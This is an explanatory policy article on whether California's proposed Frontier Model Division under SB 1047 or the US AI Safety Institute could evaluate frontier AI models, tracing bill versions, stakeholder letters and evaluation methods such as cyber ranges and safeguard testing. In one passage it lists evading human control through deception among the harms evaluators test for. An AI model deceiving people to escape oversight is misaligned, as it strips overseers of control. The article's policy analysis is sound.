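# Who could evaluate frontier AI models in 2024: California's planned Frontier Model Division or the US AI Safety Institute

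## The two bodies and what evaluating a frontier model involves

The Frontier Model Division was a state office that California's Senate Bill 1047 would have created to oversee developers of frontier AI models. The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office that started work in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both offices were meant to deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. State lawmakers and federal officials both worried that such a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, or could do serious damage while acting on its own. Checking for these dangers takes people who can examine the models, and in 2024 it was unclear which level of government would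 have them.

### Senate Bill 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary published that month by the law firm DLA Piper, says the bill required developers to make safety determinations before training a model and to report safety incidents, and placed the division inside the state's Department of Technology. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models". By the middle of the year, that meant models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million in computing, plus certain fine-tuned versions (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data). Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model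 down.

According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments of 15 August, which followed talks with industry, scrapped the division and narrowed the state Attorney General's power to act before any harm had happened. The Assembly passed the reduced bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate followed a day later by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, mainly because of its scope. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence, and he cited the federal institute's guidance on national security risks as the right kind of work. The veto therefore did not settle whether a state office could test models. The bill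 he vetoed no longer contained the division, only an appointed Board of Frontier Models with the power to approve regulations.

### The federal institute

The institute grew out of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It separately told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that later appeared in SB 1047.

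Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the institute through NIST, particularly to evaluate the most advanced models. The institute's first leaders were named in February 2024, the same month as Wiener's bill. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* lists Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped shape the order, as director, and Elham Tabassi, who had led the writing of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five more appointments, which followed on 16 April. The new head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer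 a model's answers. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* reports that by late May the institute had a base in the San Francisco area and planned to recruit there.

Kelly described the institute's purpose on 31 July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she lists testing, guidance and research. The testing included pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the developer releases it. She said explicitly that the institute was not a regulator. It also did not limit itself to models above 10^26 operations. She said that most models on the market were then at about a tenth of that, and that some smaller ones were improving in ways that surprised people.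 Her staff would therefore look at any model that showed a substantial jump in capability.

### Four jobs that "oversight" mixes together

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), describes risk assessments that developers would carry out, "to be overseen by" the division. That phrase could mean at least four different jobs, and an office equipped for one may be useless at another.

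The most demanding part of an evaluation is testing the model, which means running it to find out what it can do. A tester needs engineers who know how to get the most out of a model and specialists in the danger at issue, such as virologists or professional hackers. It also needs computing power and access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that access limited to sending questions and reading answers is too little for many rigorous audits. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) sorts what a public body would have to build up under similar headings of resources, competence and access.

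Developers already have all of this, which is the case for letting them do the testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers say knowing their own models lets them draw out better performance than an outsider could, while researchers answer that a company has a conflict of interest when the test may show its product to be dangerous. It also cites an argument by Merlin Stein and colleagues that public auditors with security clearances should evaluate models for the most critical risks.

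Checking a developer's own tests takes different skills from running them. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an outside auditor would have examined each year what the developer had done to comply and how good its internal controls were, with a right to see unredacted documents. An auditor could do all of that without running the model. The job requires independence, legal access to records and enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. Recognising one is the hard part, because a neat record of a bad test looks much like a neat record of a good one. The bill did require developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure, so a better-equipped checker could have rerun the tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), written for the European Union's AI law, proposes this stronger kind of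 checking, by a body that would vet outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of all evaluations, including the regulator's.

Somebody also has to decide what an adequate test is. Setting standards takes little legal power, but it depends on researchers who have run such tests and on long consultation with companies and academics. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, explained the use of standards with a hypothetical safety score. Europe might require a ten and the United States only a five, but unless both measure the score the same way, every company needs a separate compliance department for each.

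Finally, enforcement requires legal power, lawyers and investigators. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent after that. An enforcer that lacks knowledge of AI can hire expert witnesses, but technical skill doesn't give a testing office the right to sue. The federal government also split enforcement from testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which like the US AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department, was in charge of the reporting requirement for large training runs because it held the relevant regulatory authority, and the institute could advise it.

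People disagree about whether one office should hold several of these jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues for strict separation, in which lawmakers name the risks, standards bodies write the criteria, independent organisations evaluate, and no institution both makes the rules and checks them. Many of the bodies in that scheme do not exist yet. Kelly defended combining research, testing and guidance in one office, which she admitted was unusual for government. She said so many questions about AI safety were open that the three had to inform one another. Her argument seems stronger for a young field, where writing a good test requires first trying some bad ones. The conflict between making and checking rules also matters less when the rules are voluntary, though it would matter more if the same office could block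 a release.

### Testing a model, step by step

An evaluation starts from a possible harm. Executive Order 14110 lists several for what it calls dual-use foundation models: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. SB 1047's "critical harms" included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Evaluators can't reproduce such an attack in a laboratory, so they test for an ability that an attacker would need, such as taking over a company's computer network without human help.

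The evaluator then turns that ability into tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to the American institute, uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with some access inside the network and has to exploit the weaknesses in sequence, with each successful step making the next one possible. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Counting the completed steps gives the evaluator more information than a pass or a fail, because it distinguishes a model that reaches step 20 from one that gets stuck at step 3.

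Then the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Typing one question into a chat window would reveal little, so the evaluator gives the model software tools, carefully written instructions, room to work and repeated attempts. On "The Last Ones", the British institute gave the strongest models ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or up to a billion tokens for one model on one test. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) Too little effort at this step produces a falsely reassuring result, because a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than the model's abilities. The developers' claim to know their own models best is also strongest here.

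A raw score means little without something to compare it with, such as the scores of earlier models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the private evaluator Irregular, makes the same kind of comparison on tasks graded by difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks and 39 percent of the hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14 percent of the easy tasks and 17 percent of the hard ones. Sol's slightly better result on the hard tasks may be noise, but it may also mean that the grades did not reflect how difficult the tasks are for a model. An evaluator has to investigate such results before relying on the grades.

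Evaluators also compare models with human experts. The British institute estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model can finish alone with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at 80 percent reliability. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. At that pace a result goes out of date within the year, so evaluators have to keep testing.

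A model may be able to plan an attack but refuse when a user asks, so evaluators need to test safeguards separately, checking how well refusals and filters hold up against someone trying to get around them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British evaluation of that OpenAI model combined benchmark tasks and cyber ranges with an assessment of safeguards. Both American texts also distinguished capabilities from safeguards. Under the executive order, a model counted as dual-use even if its developer had fitted protections, and SB 1047 would have required each developer's testing procedure to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

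Evaluators must also interpret the results. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says that the range had no defenders at work, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Success there shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it is inside, but not how it would fare against a bank with a security team on duty. Test scores also cannot settle whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable", the key word in SB 1047. Whoever sets the standard or enforces the law must decide that.

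### Comparing an office with a bill

The US AI Safety Institute had named leaders, published guidance and later tested models, so people can judge it on that record. California's Frontier Model Division was only ever a proposal, and the proposal kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024: the original, ten amended texts and the final one. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still placed the division in the Department of Technology. By June, the bill had moved it to the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent body, under a five-member board. The division would also accredit the outside auditors whose certificates developers would need from 2028. The final text removed the division, kept a board but enlarged it to nine members, and brought the audits forward to 2026.

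A statement about what the division "would have done" is therefore true of some versions of the bill and false of others. It also describes duties that nobody ever had to carry out with a real budget and staff. The gap between the two bodies was smaller in the summer of 2024 than it looks now, since Kelly was still calling her institute a growing startup and much of the confidence in it also rested on what people expected it to do.

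## Three views of who could evaluate frontier models

The question of who was competent to evaluate frontier models was a side issue in the fight over SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes opponents who talked mainly about innovation and open models, which anyone can download and modify. But in letters sent in July and August 2024, companies and members of Congress also took positions on who knew enough to judge a frontier model. Some thought only federal agencies did. The bill's backers thought California could build an office that did, and others would have left the testing to developers, with private auditors to check them. Most people combined parts of more than one position.

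### The case for federal agencies

OpenAI made the fullest case for federal agencies. Its letter to Wiener of 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2024) argued that agencies with "in-depth policy and technical expertise" should handle these risks, and listed the White House's science office, NIST and the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies.

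Kwon did not explain why the defence and intelligence agencies were on the list, but presumably it was for their secret knowledge of weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps most people who try fail at. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, especially for nuclear weapons. California could hire a weapons scientist, but it couldn't grant her a federal security clearance. Secrecy seems to be the best argument against having a state evaluate these risks. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because companies and universities have much of the expertise.

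OpenAI's Kwon also wrote that if states competed with the federal government for "scarce talent and resources", they would dilute expertise that was already limited, but gave no evidence about hiring. The argument holds if everyone California hired would otherwise have worked for the federal institute. But many people with the relevant skills worked for AI companies, and hiring them into a state office would have increased the number of public evaluators. Two offices might still have bid up salaries or split a group that was barely large enough for one.

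Wiener answered the same day. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) records his remark that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. This was nearly right, since Kwon did not dispute the particular duties that the bill placed on developers, but he did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models. Wiener's office also pointed to endorsements from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Some people with national security careers therefore accepted a state law on these risks, but their support is weak evidence that a state office could test for them.

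Members of Congress reached OpenAI's conclusion for different reasons. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill significantly underdeveloped. She wrote that no standardised evaluation yet let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. A week later she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their doubt that anyone could certify certain outcomes without undermining model users' rights, including privacy.

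Lofgren's point that the tests don't exist, however, weakens the case for a federal evaluator as much as for a state one, unless federal bodies were better placed to develop the science. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) claimed that they were, in a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas. (Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, sat on the House's AI task force.) They cited fifteen committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, a staff made up mostly of scientists, engineers and legal and policy experts, and their own work to establish testbeds at NIST. They had defended California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act against federal override, but they thought the federal interest in AI was substantial enough for the state to defer.

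Of the items on that list, the testbeds are the most directly relevant to evaluation. Hearings and a well-informed staff help Congress write a law, but they don't equip anyone to run a model through a simulated network attack.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that Californians could still download a model released openly in another state, so they expected the bill to do little against weapon-makers. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make a weapon. Their argument about downloads is a good reason to doubt that a state rule would work, but it doesn't affect a state's ability to test models, because state evaluators could download the same models.

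### The case for a California office

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode Justice sponsored Wiener's bill. Their case began with the lack of a federal law. Gandhi wrote *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply to the House Democrats, on behalf of Encode Justice. In it he described Congress as "mired in gridlock" on AI and counted the TikTok ban as the one exception to its inaction on technology. He added that Congress could still pass a law overriding California's. Kohler reports that Wiener said he would welcome strong federal legislation that did so.

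On this account, California was filling a gap, and the federal government's greater competence was no objection to state action as long as it went unused. Lofgren thought the federal government was about to act. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes her as saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

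The lack of a federal law gives a state a reason to act, but the state also needs engineers, and the bill's backers pointed to California's own supply. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes the state as a hub of universities, startups and technology companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill and called it "ill-informed", but in the same interview with KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, she also said that California had the technological knowledge. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study for the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, places 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies in California. It cites an estimate that Bay Area companies accounted for 59 percent of the country's AI-related job postings in late 2023. Another count in the study puts the whole state's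 share at only 15 percent for 2023, perhaps because it includes a much wider range of jobs.

California might have struggled to hire the AI experts who lived there. Encina Advisors put average pay in the state's research and development industry, the category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, at $215,968 in 2023. Engineers who could test a frontier model very likely earned well above that. The bill's drafters seem to have recognized the difficulty, because they required CalCompute's planners to consider how the cluster might affect the state's ability to retain technology professionals in public jobs. The federal institute was also planning to recruit around San Francisco, so the location was not an advantage unique to California.

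Under the June text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the division would charge developers enough to cover the reasonable costs of its work, including a fee for each certificate of compliance they submitted. Regulators in other industries often fund themselves this way, and it would have spared the state's taxpayers the cost of a specialist payroll. But the division could spend the fees only after the Legislature appropriated them, so legislators would still have controlled its budget. The committee also believed that no existing model had reached the bill's computing threshold, so the division would have had hardly anyone to charge at the start, when it needed to hire.

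A statute could, however, compel developers to do what the federal institute, which was not a regulator, could only request. Wiener presented the bill as asking AI companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The June text would have required a senior officer of each company to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury and to describe the testing behind the certificate.

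Gandhi answered the objection that the science was immature by arguing that society can't wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it. He wrote that the bill required only reasonable care from developers, and that many of the leading companies had already promised the White House to do similar testing. He also rejected Lofgren's complaint that developers would have to obey NIST guidance that did not exist, because NIST had published guidance in July and the bill did not make it compulsory. Gandhi was right that the guidance was not compulsory, since the text had required developers to "consider" such guidance since June. But the confusion was understandable, because the sponsors' explainer, which describes an earlier version of the bill, still listed following NIST's guidance among the duties for risky models.

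Nobody in this camp claimed that California already had the skill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, explained in his long commentary *Guide to SB 1047* that the division was meant to bring people who understood frontier models into government, which he thought badly needed "to develop core competency here". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a supervising board with members from industry, academia and the open-source community, mainly to keep the division fair. It also wanted the division to be able to raise the computing threshold if models of that size proved harmless, partly so that the work would not overwhelm what the committee evidently expected to be a small office.

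The office's job would also have been limited. According to the sponsors' explainer, developers would assess their own models and "need not wait for approval from any government agency". The people who argued hardest for state capacity therefore wanted officials who could check a developer's account of its testing, not state employees to run the main tests. A state could more plausibly have built an office to check those accounts than one to run the tests.

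### The case for developers and auditors

Anthropic doubted that state officials knew enough about frontier models. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators accepted a list of changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division. It wrote that the state agencies meant to define and enforce standards "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models".

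Anthropic backed this up with its own experience. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests each generation of models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it adopts. Its leaders, including the chief executive, spent months drafting the policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. If people who build models can't write a clear testing plan at the first attempt, an office that has never built one will probably do worse, and its mistakes would bind every company. This argument is more persuasive than the general complaint that regulators are ignorant, because it identifies the knowledge they would lack. But it is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules than against checking whether a company did what it promised. The federal institute had not built a frontier model either, although it could recruit people who had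 helped to build one.

In place of the division, Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own safety and security protocol. The state would step in only if a company had no protocol, ignored the one it had, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Government Operations Agency's only remaining technical task would be to raise the threshold for covered models.

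Under this plan, a court would have judged the tests, but only after a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the prospect of such a trial would make companies careful. It also conceded that the private sector had too little incentive to manage these risks on its own, which is awkward for a plan that leaves companies to design and run the tests.

Another of Anthropic's requests would have made outside checking harder. The company asked legislators to relax the bill's requirement for precise, reproducible testing procedures, because training can take months and a developer can't describe every later test before training starts. That is a fair practical point, but an auditor who can't repeat a test has to trust the developer for much of the result. In the same letter, Anthropic also asked for a correction that would help outsiders, because the bill could be read as barring external testers from a model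 until the developer had tested it.

When Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the bill no longer included the division. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Some of the division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. Anthropic expected clear standards and a working audit industry if the agency did this well, but audits that missed the main safety questions if it did it badly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, still believed that companies were better placed than most others to find out which precautions work, but he acknowledged that the public and lawmakers could not verify companies' test results. He listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable while the field changed.

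Amodei's position on the federal role fell between OpenAI's and Wiener's. He wrote that the federal government might in theory handle national security risks best, but he feared that Congress would not act in time. Meanwhile, California could use the guidance he expected from the AI Safety Institute. Companies would test their models, auditors would check them, federal experts would advise, and state law would make the process mandatory. This would require much less expertise in Sacramento than a state testing office, but it would depend on the federal institute continuing to publish useful guidance and on auditors being independent of the companies that pay them. When it endorsed SB 53, California's next frontier AI bill, in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) again preferred federal action but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

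Other critics worried less about the division's lack of expertise than about who would control it. In July, Anthropic had warned that the division might act on its "opinions or political agenda". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* went further and called the division a "politically-controlled agency" with power to set standards alone. All five members of its supervising board would need either Senate confirmation or direct appointment by the Legislature, so a party that controlled the Legislature would control the division. Mowshowitz reports a related fear from the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball that regulators, once they exist, look for things to regulate.

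Context Fund described the appointments accurately, but elected politicians choose the heads of most public agencies, including competent ones. A member of the President's cabinet had announced the federal institute's first leaders. The criticism is stronger when political appointees need no expertise, which was largely true of the July board. It reserved seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, but none for someone who had tested a model for dangerous abilities. The August amendments added seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but also removed the office whose staff those experts might have directed.

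Context Fund suggested other ways to get models tested, including legal protection for researchers who probe them for weaknesses and a requirement that widely deployed models undergo peer review or common evaluations. Legal protection would let outsiders test models without a developer's permission and would require almost no government staff. For common evaluations, a competent public body or a trusted private one would still have to choose the tests and revise them as models improve.

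### The facts in dispute

This disagreement was partly about facts and partly about values, such as how far a state should defer to Congress. Evidence could not have settled the part about values.

People disagreed about what the division's duties would be, sometimes without noticing it. OpenAI's argument about weapons expertise is strong against an office that tests models for weapons risks, but much weaker against one that reads certificates and accredits auditors. Context Fund feared an office that wrote rules. How much expertise the division lacked depends on which of these duties would have been its main work.

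Funding and staffing were uncertain on both sides. The division's backers assumed that fees would come in and that good people would accept government salaries, while OpenAI assumed that California would draw staff away from the federal institute. The institute's hiring records could help test both staffing assumptions, but only plans exist for the division.

Anthropic's standard for skill was firsthand experience of developing frontier models, which few officials anywhere had in 2024. The usefulness of a government office's tests depended partly on whether it could hire enough people with that experience from companies, and whether the tests would then find anything that the developers' own tests had missed.

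The three possible evaluators differed in what they could access. The division could have used its legal powers to demand documents, but reading about a model is a poor substitute for running it. The institute, with its security clearances, might get access to the model itself and to classified information about weapons, provided that developers and other agencies cooperated. Auditors would see only what the law or their clients allowed.

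The two sides came closest to agreeing on computing power. Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support CalCompute research but noted that its funding was unclear. CalCompute's backers said the cluster would serve academics, startups and community groups and would also support safety research, so its use by a state evaluator was at most a possibility.

Finally, an evaluator is of little use if the next administration can close it. OpenAI's confidence in Washington rested largely on an executive order, which a new president could revoke, and voluntary commitments, which companies could abandon. OpenAI had also endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give the AI Safety Institute the congressional backing it still lacked. A state office with its own statute would have been harder to abolish, but California's legislators had removed the division from the state bill six days before OpenAI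 sent its letter.

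## What the California body was asked to do

Legislators wrote several lists of duties for the Frontier Model Division between March and July 2024, none of which included running a model. Developers would do the testing, and the division would read their reports. Its other duties changed between versions, and some versions would have needed staff with deep knowledge of testing.

### A division in the Department of Technology

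The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's 20 March version, lists the division's early duties. The division would belong to the Department of Technology, whose director advised the governor on the state's own computer systems and tried to keep their costs down. It would review developers' annual reports certifying compliance, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, and issue guidance, standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from dangerous models. It would also publish anonymised reports of safety incidents, draft model jury instructions, give the Legislature technical advice on other AI bills, and run confidential meetings where developers could share methods without breaking antitrust law.

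Issuing guidance was the most important of these duties. The bill required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the division and NIST as well as industry best practices. A coalition of industry groups objected that it was unclear what would count as a best practice, and asked legislators to let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Wiener replied that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field would keep changing. By 20 June, the bill only required developers to consider the guidance.

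The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted stronger checks and proposed that legislators either let the division audit developers itself or require audits by firms that the division had certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee leaned towards independent audits because oversight would need "technological sophistication", though it also suggested building up the division's resources. In June, legislators chose private auditors. Audits by the division would have checked developers' compliance rather than tested their models.

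The 5 June version of the bill came closer than any later version to having the division test models. In the text the California Legislature printed, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. After training, the developer had to test the model and send the division its methods and results. The division had until July 2026 to publish technical thresholds and benchmarks for deciding which models qualified. Its staff would have had to choose tests for capabilities such as helping to build a biological weapon, and set the score below which a model counted as harmless. They probably could not have done that well without first trying the tests on several models.

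Under the same version, a developer could not reasonably claim an exemption if it had overlooked a weakness in its testing that another developer, NIST or the division had already identified. The drafters evidently thought the division might find faults in companies' test methods.

The exemption was removed later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains that developers would have had to claim it before training, when there was no model to assess. The committee also thought it made little sense to treat all models above a certain size as risky and then exempt some of them. The duty to publish benchmarks for the exemption was removed too, and no later version of the bill contained anything as demanding.

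### A board, auditors and thresholds

The amendments of 20 June moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and gave it two larger powers. It would accredit the auditors whom developers needed from 2028, and from 2027 it would reset the computing thresholds that defined a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that the division could then decide both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied, so the committee placed the five-member Board of Frontier Models above the division. The governor would fill the seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one member.

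Accrediting auditors was probably the division's strongest power. From 2028, no developer could have released a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor, so the division could have raised the quality of testing, without testing anything itself, by refusing to accredit weak firms. It lost this power within two weeks, in the text of 3 July. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and attach the report to their annual certificate. They could choose any auditor who followed best practices for auditors, and the division would only issue guidance on how to conduct an audit.

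The July text lists twelve duties for the division, a few of them clerical, such as adjusting the bill's dollar amounts for inflation each year. The phrase "model evaluation" appears once in the list, in a provision for an advisory committee on open-source AI to write evaluation guidelines for models that could not cause critical harm.

### The August amendments

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over what he called the division's three most important responsibilities: resetting the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Each of these still needed knowledgeable staff, so the saving may have been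 small. Legislators probably cared at least as much about the opposition to a new regulator.

In its July letter, Anthropic had given a different reason for abolishing the division. It argued that the state would no longer need an office to define standards if it stopped enforcing them before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted only part of that argument, and Anthropic later said the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original.

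The state's power over auditors grew, because the agency would issue binding requirements, whereas the division could only have advised auditors. Under the final text passed by the Legislature, the Attorney General could also seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. Audits would begin in January 2026, two years earlier than in the July text, but the agency had until January 2027 to issue its rules, so the first audits might have taken place before the rules existed. There were also few auditors to hire. Even in 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 53, described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow.

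The board grew from five members to nine and would have to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would fill the industry and open-source seats and the new seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, again subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This rule would have excluded almost everyone then working for a frontier developer, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to a former employee who had sold any shares.

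Under the amended bill, developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General instead of the division, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The Attorney General had always been the bill's main enforcer, but under earlier versions would have had the division's technical advice. The final text did not require any state official to review the developers' statements or judge the tests described in them.

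The table compares the main duties in four versions. "Agency" means the Government Operations Agency.

| Duty | 5 June | 20 June | 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' yearly compliance reports | Division reviews them | Division reviews them | Division reviews them | Attorney General receives them |
| Technical advice to the Attorney General | Division | Division | Division | Nobody |
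| Auditors | Division runs optional accreditation | Division accredits; certificate compulsory from 2028 | Division issues guidance; audits compulsory from 2028 | Agency issues binding rules; audits compulsory from 2026 |
| Safety guidance | Division | Division | Division | Agency, with the board's approval |
| Incident reports | Division publishes them without names | Division publishes them without names | Division publishes them without names | Attorney General receives them |
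| Guidance on AI emergencies | Division | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Model jury instructions | Division drafts them | Division drafts them | Division drafts them | Nobody |
| Fees | Division | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Computing thresholds | Division issues guidance by July 2026 | Division sets them from 2027 | Division sets them from 2027 | Agency sets them from 2027, with the board's approval |

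### The expertise each duty demanded

Any state agency could have handled the fees, which required accountants and an estimate of the office's costs. Trial lawyers could have drafted most of the model jury instructions. But the July text also required the instructions to explain how to judge whether a developer's safety and security protocol was better or worse than those of similar companies. To write that part, a lawyer would have needed help from someone who had read several protocols and could tell a strict test from a lenient one.

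Publishing incident reports without names is work for a security engineer. Only a handful of companies could train a covered model, so a few technical details could reveal whose model was involved. The person editing a report would have to know which details identified the developer and which ones other developers needed to avoid the same failure.

The division's emergency guidance had to describe which kinds of AI event would likely justify a state of emergency and what orders a governor could then give. Emergency planners know how to write such guidance for earthquakes and fires, but for AI they would have needed colleagues who understood how thieves might steal a model, how a model might act without instructions, and what would stop working if a company switched it off. The final text did require developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

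Accrediting auditors would have required knowledge of ordinary audit practice, such as how to keep an auditor independent of the client paying for the audit, and enough experience of AI testing to recognise whether a firm's staff could spot a bad evaluation. Few people have both. Under the July text, the division would have needed the same knowledge to write its guidance for auditors, but a mistake would have done less damage because auditors could ignore the guidance.

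The division would have needed researchers to write its safety guidance. It was to spell out developers' duties in more detail and review the guidance every two years, so its staff would have had to follow new work on both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. They could have relied on NIST for much of this.

The division's main job was to review compliance reports. Under the July text, a developer had to describe the harms its model might cause, the result of its own risk assessment, the testing behind the report, and the risk that its protocol might be insufficient. The division would summarise its findings for the public and tell the Attorney General about possible violations. Its staff would need to know about testing to judge a report rather than just check that it was complete.

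### Resetting the 10^26 threshold

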